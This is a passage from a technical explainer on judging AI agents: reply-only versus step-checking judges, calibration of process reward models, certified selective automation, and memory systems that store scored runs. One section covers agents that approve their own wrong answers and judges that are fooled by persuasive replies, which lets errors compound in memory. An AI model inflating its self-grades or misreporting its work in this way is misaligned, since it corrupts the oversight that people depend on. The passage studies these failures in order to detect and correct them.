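| Requests the policy for an invented product | Silent | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without confirming eligibility | Half silent, half loud | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | Loud | No | 76% | 100% |
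| Stops before acting | Loud | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Silent | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| *Clean runs wrongly flagged* | | | 33% | 0% |

In the third row, a judge that reads only the reply flags three quarters of the refunds made without an eligibility check, but it can't have detected the missing check, because the reply is word for word the same as in the clean run. The judge was reacting to the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund and none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly refused an expired, non-refundable or misattributed order. The eligibility check is only missing in runs that end in a refund, so a judge that tends to flag refunds will appear to detect this fault.

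Paired discrimination removes this effect:

$$\Delta = \text{flag rate on faulty runs} - \text{flag rate on the clean runs they came from}$$

A judge scores +1 if it detects every fault and never flags a clean run, and 0 if it flags runs equally often with and without the fault, however high its recall. The judge that read only the reply had 84% recall on loud faults but scored +0.393, and had 45% recall on silent faults but scored +0.048. Those scores come entirely from the two faults that change the reply, which are early stops among the loud faults and invented promises among the silent ones. The judge that checked each step scored +0.829 over all faults.

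Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters shows why this matters when choosing a small judge. Told to check each step, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, and its standard F1, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are right, was a respectable 0.85, but its paired discrimination was −0.012. ProcessBench's version of F1 would have been zero because the model flagged every clean run. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it could often locate a fault even though it couldn't tell whether a run had one.

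### What the judge reads and what the prompt asks

The two 14B judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they read. In October 2026 Mohammadi separated these by running all four combinations, this time with every faulty run paired:

| The judge reads | The prompt asks it to | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.46 | 23% |
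| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.49 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.60 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.53 | 0% |

Access to the steps makes the largest difference. But a judge that has the steps and is asked about the reply still misses almost a third of the faults that leave the reply unchanged. It caught all 100 refunds that were unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of 50 repeated lookups. A developer who wants a judge to check the process has to ask for that explicitly.

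The rerun also used a newer version of the software that runs the model. With the same weights and prompt, the reply-only judge's recall on the first four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination on those faults stayed at zero. The step-checking judge gave the same verdict as before on 392 of 400 runs. A record of the evaluator's version should therefore include the version of this software.

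None of the four combinations handled invented promises well. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, which appears nowhere in the record. The step-checking judge found all six steps correct and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92. In the original test, this judge caught all 8 promises of a voucher but only 1 of the 42 other invented promises. In at least 11 of its misses, it mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. Claims in the final reply probably need a separate check.

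A majority vote of three samples was no more accurate than a single sample, because the samples tended to make the same mistakes, and it took 30.2 seconds per run instead of 10.4. In 32 of the 42 cases that the vote got wrong, all three samples missed the invented promise. Eight rules written in ordinary code caught every fault of four types, including the missing eligibility check, with no false alarms and almost no computation. They missed every repeated lookup and every invented promise.

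The faults in this test are artificial, and each run has only one. To test the judges on natural mistakes, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 cases itself. The rules and a check of the outcome identified 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that had passed. Thirteen failures are too few to rank the judges, and the same model was both agent and judge. Still, the step-checking judge's drop from 88% on planted early stops to 46% on natural ones suggests that results on planted faults may not predict how well a judge finds natural ones.

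### Position, padding and family loyalty

Some errors come from features of the text unrelated to its quality. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measured two of these by damaging good answers in a known way and asking a judge to choose between the original and the damaged copy. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, compared every pair twice, once in each order.

In English and Hindi, the judge was more likely to choose the good answer when it came first, by 7 and 9 percentage points. In Arabic and Swahili, it was more likely to do so when the good answer came second, by 4 and 8 points. These averages understate how often the order changed the verdict, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili pairs.

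KC tested whether the judge prefers longer answers by padding answers with repeated sentences. The judge preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). Each language had ten original answers, so the difference is suggestive at best. KC also designed a version of the test for agents, which pads a trajectory with repeated steps, but reports results only for written answers.

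The order of the actions matters when an evaluator chooses between them, so *ToolPRMBench* shuffles its two actions. Order isn't a factor when an evaluator scores one step at a time, but padding can affect both kinds of evaluation.

A judge may also be too lenient toward models from its own family. *Counsel* tested this with judges and agents from two families, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and Alibaba's Qwen3, and found no significant leniency in any judge. However, the test compared how often a judge flagged different agents, which also depends on how many mistakes those agents made.

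Human checks in *Counsel* found that, on customer-service runs, the GPT-OSS judge with high reasoning effort raised false flags in 11% of cases when the agent was also GPT-OSS and in 24% when it was Qwen3. The difference could be a sign of bias, or Qwen3 could have made fewer real mistakes, leaving fewer correct flags to raise. The Qwen3 judge's false-flag rates were similar for both agents, at about 10% for GPT-OSS and 11% for its own family.

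### False alarms in long runs

The same checks show how often a flag is wrong in practice. People reviewed 1,131 flags from three judges in *Counsel*, on customer-service and data-analysis runs:

| Judge | Right place, right reason | Right place, poor reason | False flag | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 250 | 112 | 68 | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 157 | 109 | 187 | 41% |
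| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 | 13% |

With more reasoning, GPT-OSS made more correct flags and far fewer false ones. Qwen3 had the lowest share of false flags but found fewer errors. Nobody reviewed the steps that the judges passed, so the number of errors that all three missed is unknown.

Even a low rate of false flags adds up over a long run, which is also why taking the minimum step score works best for short ones. If an evaluator independently flags 2% of sound steps, the chance that a clean run of 30 steps gets at least one flag is

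$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

If an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run of 156 steps, the average length in *LongRCA Bench*, is about 96%. To keep false alarms to 5% of clean 30-step runs, the evaluator could flag only about one sound step in 585.

An evaluator's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. One that applies the refund policy incorrectly may wrongly flag several steps in the same run, so the false flags fall in fewer runs. In the extreme case, it flags every step in 2% of clean runs and none in the rest. A developer can measure the actual share of clean runs affected, between 2% and 45%, by testing the evaluator on complete clean runs instead of isolated steps.

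How often a flag is correct also depends on the share of runs that are faulty. If a shop handles 1,000 refunds, each in a 30-step run, and 50 of the runs are faulty, the evaluator in the first calculation would flag about 432 of the 950 clean runs. Even if it caught all 50 faulty runs, only about one in ten flagged runs would contain a fault.

Small tests can't rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to make many of an evaluator's flags wrong. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 370 clean runs with no false alarms.

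## When a single score can be trusted, and when to ask a person

Suppose an evaluator gives the refund agent's third step a score of 0.8, and the shop has to decide whether to let the agent continue or ask a person to check. The score is easy to use if about 80% of steps that get 0.8 are good. An evaluator is well calibrated if its scores match how often the steps are good. Many evaluators are not well calibrated, including some that are very good at telling better steps from worse ones.

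### Good ranking, wrong numbers

Here are results for an invented evaluator tested on 400 steps:

| Score | Steps with this score | Share that are good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A higher score always goes with a larger share of good steps, so the evaluator is useful for choosing between candidates. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the order of the scores matters for that choice. But a shop that lets the agent continue whenever a step scores 0.8 or above would approve all 400 steps, half of which are bad.

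The usual measure of the problem is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the scores into ranges, called bins, and compares the average score $\bar{s}_b$ in each bin with the share of good steps $\bar{y}_b$. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more steps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\big|$$

The evaluator in the table has an ECE of 0.375. An evaluator that gave every step 0.5 would get a perfect ECE of zero because half the steps are good, but its scores couldn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

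The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and result, partly corrects for this. It is 0.37 for the overconfident evaluator in the table, 0.25 for one that always answers 0.5, and 0.20 for one that ranks the steps the same way as the first but assigns them accurate probabilities. The evaluator that always answers 0.5 still scores better than the overconfident one, even though it can't rank the steps, so a developer should check the ranking separately.

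Park and colleagues tested the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter evaluator. They treated its scores as estimates of the chance that a model would go on to solve the problem, and checked those estimates against restarts. For a small reasoning model, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.110 on a standard set of competition problems and 0.508 on problems from AIME, a harder American contest. Most of the errors were overestimates.

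Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, used Park and colleagues' published data and got 0.188 and 0.770 for the same evaluator and model. ECE figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Some of the error may also come from training the Qwen team's evaluator partly on a judge model's verdicts on correctness, since a correct step in a very hard problem can still have a low value.

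Overestimates are expensive when a program uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For $C = 0.99$, a score of 0.9 calls for two attempts. If the true chance is 0.3, the program needs 13, and two attempts succeed only 51% of the time. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the original scores led the program to make about one attempt per problem, and a model with 1 billion parameters solved 22.8% of the standard problems. With corrected scores it solved 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached with 64 attempts at every problem, and used about 64% as many attempts.

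The simplest corrections apply one curve to all scores, for example by lowering every 0.9 to 0.6. This works if the evaluator is equally overconfident everywhere, but it did badly on the AIME problems. Park and colleagues instead replaced the evaluator's last layer with one that estimates a low, a middle and a high value for the chance of success, and trained it on restarts from 500 problems. The ECE for the reasoning model on AIME fell from 0.508 to 0.069. (Low errors are easier to reach on AIME, since an evaluator that expects failure almost everywhere will usually be right.)

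Correction can't make up for a poor evaluator. Ma and colleagues' method usually improved calibration, but when they applied it to a weaker evaluator, the Brier score for one model's solutions got worse, from 0.143 to 0.216.

### Evaluators that report their own uncertainty

Even a calibrated score of 0.8 can rest on strong evidence or weak evidence. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, built an evaluator that gives two numbers for each step. The mean $\mu$ is the estimated chance of success, and the concentration $\kappa$ is high when the true chance is likely to be close to that estimate. Together they give a spread:

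$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

Subtracting the spread from the mean gives a cautious score. Two steps with the same mean can then come out quite differently:

| | Mean | Concentration | Spread | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.8 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Step B | 0.8 | 63 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

A shop that requires a score of 0.7 would accept step B and send step A to a person. Li and colleagues multiply the spread by a constant (1 in this example) before subtracting it, so a developer can make the score more or less cautious by changing the constant.

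The evaluator learns its concentration from restarts. For each partial solution, the training data records how many of 16 continuations succeeded. Standard training treats 13 out of 16 as if the true chance were exactly 0.8125. Li and colleagues' training instead rewards the evaluator for giving a high probability to the observed count $K$ out of $N$:

$$P(K) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\mu\kappa,\; N-K+(1-\mu)\kappa)}{B(\mu\kappa,\; (1-\mu)\kappa)}$$

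where $B$ is the beta function. If 13 continuations succeed, the numbers for step B give that count a probability of 22%, and those for step A only 9%. If just 8 succeed, step B's numbers give 1.1% and step A's 3.4%. High concentration therefore pays off in training when the mean is about right and costs more when it is wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the evaluator on mathematics problems with pictures by having it choose the best of 16 solutions. The selection rule penalised steps whose spread was above a limit. Accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points higher than with standard training, depending on the model they built the evaluator from. They also used the cautious score to decide when to stop generating solutions, which cut token use by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy.

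The evaluator detected faulty steps about as well as a standard one. But that test used only the mean score, so it is still unclear whether people would find more mistakes by checking the steps whose scores have the largest spread.

A large concentration can also be misleading if the evaluator learned from a different agent. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a score $r$ into two parts:

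$$r - q_{\text{new}} = (r - q_{\text{old}}) + (q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}})$$

$q_{\text{old}}$ is the chance of success for the agent that produced the training labels, and $q_{\text{new}}$ is the chance for the agent now in use. If the score is 0.85, $q_{\text{old}}$ is 0.80 and $q_{\text{new}}$ is 0.50, the total error is 0.35. Of that, 0.05 is the evaluator's error about the old agent, and 0.30 comes from the change of agent.

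The evaluator has 20 small scoring layers on top of one shared model. Another network learns how much weight to give each layer for a given step, using restart data that was not used to train the layers. A final adjustment favors lower scores by multiplying each layer's weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is the layer's score, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. If two layers with equal initial weights give scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the lower score gets 88% of the weight, and the combined score is 0.81 instead of 0.85.

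Qiao and colleagues compared the evaluators on four sets of questions with pictures, after training Li and colleagues' version again themselves:

| Evaluator | Average ECE | Correct answers, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.257 | 54.96% |
| Li and colleagues | 0.286 | 55.65% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 0.186 | 56.50% |

Li and colleagues' evaluator chose better solutions than the standard one but was worse calibrated, which again shows that an evaluator can improve at one without improving at the other. Qiao and colleagues' evaluator did best on both, but its ECE of 0.186 is still too high to treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success. The final adjustment is also limited because a weighted average can't fall below the lowest score in it. If all 20 layers give about 0.85, the combined score stays at about 0.85, however weak the new agent is.

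### Automating the clear cases

In selective automation, the evaluator decides only the clear cases. It rejects anything that scores below a low threshold and approves anything that scores above a high one, both set by the developer. A person decides everything in between.

In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply this to complete agent runs. They trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to read a run and answer "SUCCESS" or "FAIL". Its score is the probability of "SUCCESS" relative to "FAIL". The training penalised rejecting a successful run at least as heavily as approving a failed one.

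The rejection threshold is set as follows:

1. Collect runs whose true outcomes are known, from tasks that the judge has not trained on, and group them by task.
2. Take 40 possible thresholds, spread across the judge's scores.
3. Draw tasks at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original set. For each threshold, work out what share of the rejected runs had in fact succeeded.
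4. Repeat the draw many times. A threshold passes if that share is at most 10% in at least 99.875% of the draws.
5. Use the passing threshold that rejects the most runs.

The 99.875% figure comes from dividing an allowed 5% risk among the 40 thresholds, because trying more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. This gives 95% confidence that at most 10% of the automatic rejections are wrong. That limit applies only on average, so the judge could still be wrong about nearly every run of one rare type.

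Drawing whole tasks matters because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With an error limit of 20%, a simpler method that treats runs as independent accepted a threshold that automated 98% of one collection. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit 17.5% of the time, although the method's guaranteed rate was at most 5%.

The paper's own guarantee is approximate and gets more accurate with more tasks. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, it failed in at most 1% of trials. It also requires new runs to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and any mistakes in the outcome labels carry over into it.

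With a 10% limit, the judge could replace human review for 29.7% of runs on customer-service tasks and 58.5% on web tasks, with observed error rates of 1.2% and 2.7%. At six minutes of review per run, this would save about 30 and 59 hours per thousand runs. The method certified a lower share of runs on the smaller calibration sets (15.0% and 53.7%), so the customer-service figure in particular depends on the sample.

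All of these decisions are rejections. At the 10% limit, the method certified no automatic approvals on any of the seven collections, so a person would still have to review every run that looked successful. For code repairs, it certified no rejections either, because the outcome depended on hidden tests that the judge could not see.

Better calibration would not change any of this. The method uses only the order of the scores, so the overconfident evaluator in the first table would do exactly as well as a calibrated one with the same ranking. The share of failed runs matters much more. Gan and colleagues fitted a rough formula for the share that a judge can take over:

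$$1.08\,(1-\pi)(2A-1) - 0.05$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's success rate and $A$ is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a random successful run above a random failed one. With $A = 0.9$, the formula gives 38% for an agent that succeeds half the time and nothing for one that succeeds 95% of the time. It rests on only seven collections, but the reason is simple: a good agent leaves few failures to reject.

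### From whole runs to single steps

A team that wants to automate decisions about steps needs trusted step labels, which are harder to get than outcomes because people often disagree about steps. When the team resamples its data, it also has to keep all the steps from one task together, because they are correlated. The correlation divides the effective sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of steps per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. For example, eight runs of 30 steps give 240 steps per task, but with a correlation of only 0.1, they contain about as much information as 10 independent steps.

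An error limit of 10% would also be far too loose. If the evaluator approved every step of a 30-step run and 10% of its approvals were wrong, the average run would contain three bad steps. For 90% of runs to have no bad steps, only about one approval in 285 could be wrong, assuming errors are independent. Most steps are sound, so automating approvals would save the most work, but Gan and colleagues could not certify approvals even at a 10% error limit.

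Acting on a step also changes the steps that follow. If a person stops the refund agent at step 3 and asks for a photograph, the calibration data may contain no runs like the one that results. The shop would need to collect its calibration data with the reviews already in place.

### When the agent changes

Suppose the shop sets a rejection threshold and then improves its agent, raising the success rate from 52% to 90%. The judge stays the same, and is as good as before at recognising both successes and failures:

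| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 520 | 900 |
| Failed runs | 480 | 100 |
| Successful runs rejected | 15 | 26 |
| Failed runs rejected | 285 | 59 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 5% | 31% |

The guarantee fails because the agent got better. With fewer failures to reject, a larger share of the judge's rejections are wrong. In practice the judge may also become less accurate, since a new agent can make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

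This kind of guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) states this assumption for a method that gives unreliable scores less weight during training. But training changes the model whose answers are being scored, so the assumption becomes less plausible as training goes on.

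Park and colleagues found that an evaluator's calibration can depend heavily on which agent it scores. On the same standard problems, the Qwen team's evaluator had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098 for solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 0.279 for those by a 1-billion-parameter general model. Park and colleagues corrected the scores using new restarts from each model. This method needs no human labels, but it works only where a program can check the answers.

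A change of task can have a similar effect. When Gan and colleagues trained a judge without any customer-service runs, it could take over only 4.5% of those runs, while a judge trained without web tasks could take over 56.0% of the web runs. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the scores, and Gan and colleagues found it only by testing each judge on labelled runs.

After changing its agent, the shop should therefore send the judge's rejections back to people for a while. If they check 29 randomly chosen rejections, each from a different task, and all 29 are right, the shop can again be 95% confident that fewer than 10% are wrong, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. A check that allows for one mistake needs 46 rejections. The new agent in the table produces only about 85 rejections per thousand runs, so even the smaller check would take around 340 runs.

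## Updating memory and instructions with scores

Scores can change what an agent does without changing the model's weights. After each run, an evaluator scores the result, and the system stores the run, or a lesson drawn from it, as text with the score attached. When a similar task arrives, a search program finds the closest entries and adds them to the model's prompt. The agent can't replay the old runs, so how much it relies on an entry depends on its text and score.

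Suppose an evaluator reads only the refund agent's last message and marks the lamp run as a success. The system saves the entry "Broken lamp: customer reported damage, refund issued, success" to memory. When someone later reports a broken mirror, the search program returns the lamp entry, and the agent again pays without asking for a photograph. That run also ends in a refund, so the evaluator marks it as a success, and memory now contains two runs with the same mistake, both marked as successes.

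### From retrying one task to lessons for new ones

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this loop. One model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model reads the attempt and its score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The agent then retries the task with up to three of these notes in its prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, one agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, tried to use the lamp at the wrong desk, and failed. The note identified the right desk, and the second attempt succeeded.

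The evaluator for these chores could be as simple as a rule that called for a note if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. Without notes, it stopped improving after about six rounds.

In programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests and stopped when its program passed them. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, the rate fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the agent's tests. Of the programs that passed them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

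Another experiment removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 68% with both tests and notes. With notes but no tests it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and broke it with further changes. With tests but no notes it solved 60%. On these problems, the agent improved only when it had both a reliable score from the tests and an explanation in its notes.

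These notes help with a task the agent has already tried. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons for new tasks. A judge model labels each finished run a success or a failure without seeing the right answer. A language model then extracts strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. For a new task, the system retrieves the lessons from the most similar past runs.

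The table shows the share of tasks completed on WebArena, the set of simulated websites, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix:

| Agent's model | Tasks | No memory | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 34.2% | 38.8% |
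| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 54.0% | 57.4% |

Learning from failures accounted for part of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of WebArena's shopping tasks with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both. An older method that stores successful routines dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failed runs. Failed runs are probably useful only if the memory presents them as warnings.

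The judge's labels were right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with different levels of accuracy and found that the agent did about equally well with any judge between 70% and 90% accurate. They conclude that the method is robust to a noisy judge. However, they simulated the mistakes by flipping correct labels at random, and a real judge is likely to make the same mistake repeatedly. If a judge wrongly approves a refund at random, the neighbouring entries in memory will usually contradict it, but if the judge approves every refund without proof, those entries will contain the same mistake.

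### Full records or summaries

A summary takes up less of the prompt than the full record of a run, but it can leave out important details. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with full records, using seven models and seven text games. The agent played 30 practice games under lenient rules and scored each of its own moves. A program computed the true scores but did not show them to the agent. After every three practice games, the agent played three test games, usually under stricter rules. In Minesweeper, for example, the agent had extra lives in practice games, but hitting one mine ended a test game.

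One version of each agent saw the scored record of its earlier games, and the other saw a summary it had written from that record. In 49 comparisons (every model on every game), the summary led to more improvement 25 times and the full record 21 times, with three ties.

Summaries did best in Tetris, where they won five of the seven comparisons. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote itself advice that applies to any board, which was to look at the next block as well as the current one and to keep the surface low without holes. In Plants vs. Zombies, a game about defending several lanes, GPT-5.5 averaged 44.0 points with the full record and 33.5 with a summary. Its summary sensibly recommended early defence and covering threatened lanes, but gave too little detail about when to take each action.

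How accurately the agents scored their own moves varied by game. On whether a move had earned any points, they agreed with the program 88% of the time in Snake but only 50% in a game about tracking chess pieces. More surprisingly, the agent didn't improve more at the next test when its scores were more accurate (the correlation was −0.01). Shi and colleagues infer that an agent can recognise a good move and still fail to turn it into a rule it can use. That may be true, but with only three test games at a time, the measure of improvement is noisy and could hide a real link.

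Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was also trained on its own scored games. In a game about whether to trust an opponent, its score rose from 0 to as high as 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 and never recovered, and in three other games it stayed at zero. A developer can delete a bad memory entry, but undoing bad training means going back to an earlier version of the model.

### Rewriting the instructions

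Agents see a memory entry only when the search program retrieves it, but the standing instructions apply to every run. In OpenAI's example with the regulatory document, a program rewrote the instructions until the summaries scored well enough. Two methods from 2025 make more use of the evaluator's written reasons. In *GEPA*, a language model reads complete runs and the feedback on them, then proposes a new prompt. GEPA keeps several prompts that each do best on some of the tasks, instead of only the one with the best average score. *Agentic Context Engineering* keeps the instructions as a list of separate entries and makes small edits, because a model that keeps rewriting the whole text tends to lose useful details.

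A written reason such as "no evidence of damage requested" is already close to an instruction. But if the reason is wrong, the new instruction will mislead the agent with every customer.

### Agents that approve their own mistakes

In a benchmark, a program can check the answer before anything enters memory, but an agent at work usually has to rely on its own judgement or another model's. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often models approve their own wrong answers. They asked the models factual questions, had them grade their own answers, and then checked the grades against the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not determine the correct answers in exactly the same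 way for every model.

Inflated scores can spread mistakes in two ways. The first is through retrieval, if the search program prefers entries with high scores. Suppose it picks entries with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the stored score and $T$ controls how strongly it prefers high scores. Memory holds 90 correct entries, which all score 1, and 10 wrong ones. With $T = 0.5$, if the wrong entries correctly score 0, they make up

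$$\frac{10}{10 + 90e^{2}} \approx 1.5\%$$

of what the agent retrieves. If they score 0.8 instead, their share rises to 6.9%, more than four times as much.

Many systems search only by similarity, so scores don't affect what they retrieve. Inflated scores can still spread errors, because the agent sees the score next to each entry and is more likely to copy one marked "correct". If it follows 60% of the entries marked correct and 20% of those marked wrong, marking a wrong entry correct triples its influence. If scores also affect retrieval, the two effects multiply, and a wrong entry in this example would have about 14 times the influence it should.

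### How far the errors build up

Each mistaken approval makes later mistakes more likely, and these can win approval too. Asadolahi and colleagues model this with four numbers. The agent's error rate is $e_0$ when none of its trusted memory is wrong, and $\kappa$, the coupling, measures how much wrong memory adds to it. If a share $p$ of trusted memory is wrong, the error rate is

$$e = e_0 + \kappa p$$

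The evaluator approves wrong work with probability $\ell$ (its leniency) and correct work with probability $s$. Of the newly approved entries, the share that is wrong is

$$q = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

Take a base error rate of 0.4, a leniency of 0.4, a 0.9 chance of approving correct work, and a coupling of 0.38. In the first 100 tasks, the agent gets 40 wrong and 60 right. The evaluator approves 16 of the wrong answers and 54 of the right ones, so 16 of 70 trusted entries are wrong, or 23%. Without feedback, the share would stay there. With feedback, the agent's error rate rises to 49% in the next round, and more wrong entries get in. If each round's entries replace the previous ones, the numbers develop like this:

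| Round | Wrong share of trusted memory at the start | Agent's error rate | Wrong share of new trusted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 48.7% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 29.7% | 51.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 31.9% | 52.1% | 32.6% |
| Eventually | 33.0% | 52.5% | 33.0% |

The share of trusted memory entries that are wrong settles near 33%, because each round adds only about a third as much new error as the one before. Halving the leniency to 0.2 would lower the final share to 16%. With the other values unchanged, raising the coupling above about 0.63 would leave the model with only one stable point, where every trusted entry is wrong.

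### Why stronger judges did not repair the memory

One remedy is to have a better model regrade the entries. Asadolahi and colleagues tested this on 300 of Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers. They used each verifier to lower the scores of suspicious entries, without changing the answers, and then measured how well the stored scores correlated with the truth. The correlation was 0.22 before any correction.

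| Verifier | Correlation of its errors with the original inflation | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of stored scores with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again several times | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
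| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Verifier that looks up evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The larger GPT models judged the answers better than the smallest, but they tended to overrate the same answers as Claude. Combining the three models didn't help much because they also shared mistakes. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Adjusting all the stored scores with one curve couldn't help either, because right and wrong answers with the same score would still have equal scores afterwards.

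The verifier that looked up evidence did far better. Of the 144 answers that Claude had approved, only 15 were correct. The verifier lowered the scores of 123 answers, all of them wrong, which left 21 trusted entries, including all 15 correct ones. Lowering 123 scores at random made the memory worse, since about 13 of the correct answers lost their scores too. (The 129 approved wrong answers imply a leniency of at least 45%, so these 300 answers seem to come from a less favourable sample than the one behind the 31%.)

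The researchers explain the results with a requirement that a verifier's errors be independent of the agent's. Let $b$ be the inflation of an entry's score and $\nu$ the verifier's error. They split the verifier's error into a part that repeats the inflation and a part that doesn't:

$$\nu = \beta b + \eta$$

The best possible correction then removes this share of the variance in the inflation:

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

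If $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ is 1 and $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ is 0.2, a verifier that repeats 80% of the inflation ($\beta = 0.8$) can remove at most 17% of the variance, while one that repeats 10% can remove up to 80%. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, moving the stored scores towards the verifier's makes them worse.

Asadolahi and colleagues call independence a necessary condition for repair, but their formula supports a weaker claim. A verifier that shares some of the agent's errors can still help a little, as GPT-5.4 did. Their experiment also doesn't separate independence from accuracy, because the only judge that saw the evidence also gave by far the most accurate scores. Giving GPT-5.4 the same documents would show whether it still repeated Claude's mistakes. Independence is not enough, since the method of answering again had nearly independent errors but barely improved the memory.

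The practical advice for the refund agent is the same under either explanation. Checking whether the customer's file contains a photograph gives the shop information that the agent didn't use in its judgement. Asking a larger model whether the lamp run looks fine adds little if that model reads the same persuasive report.

### The test on database queries

To test whether inflated scores make an agent worse at its work, Asadolahi and colleagues used BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions about real databases. The agent turns each question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. It retrieved the four most similar past questions with their queries and grades, wrote a new query, graded it, and saved it. Its leniency on BIRD was 0.76, much worse than on the factual questions.

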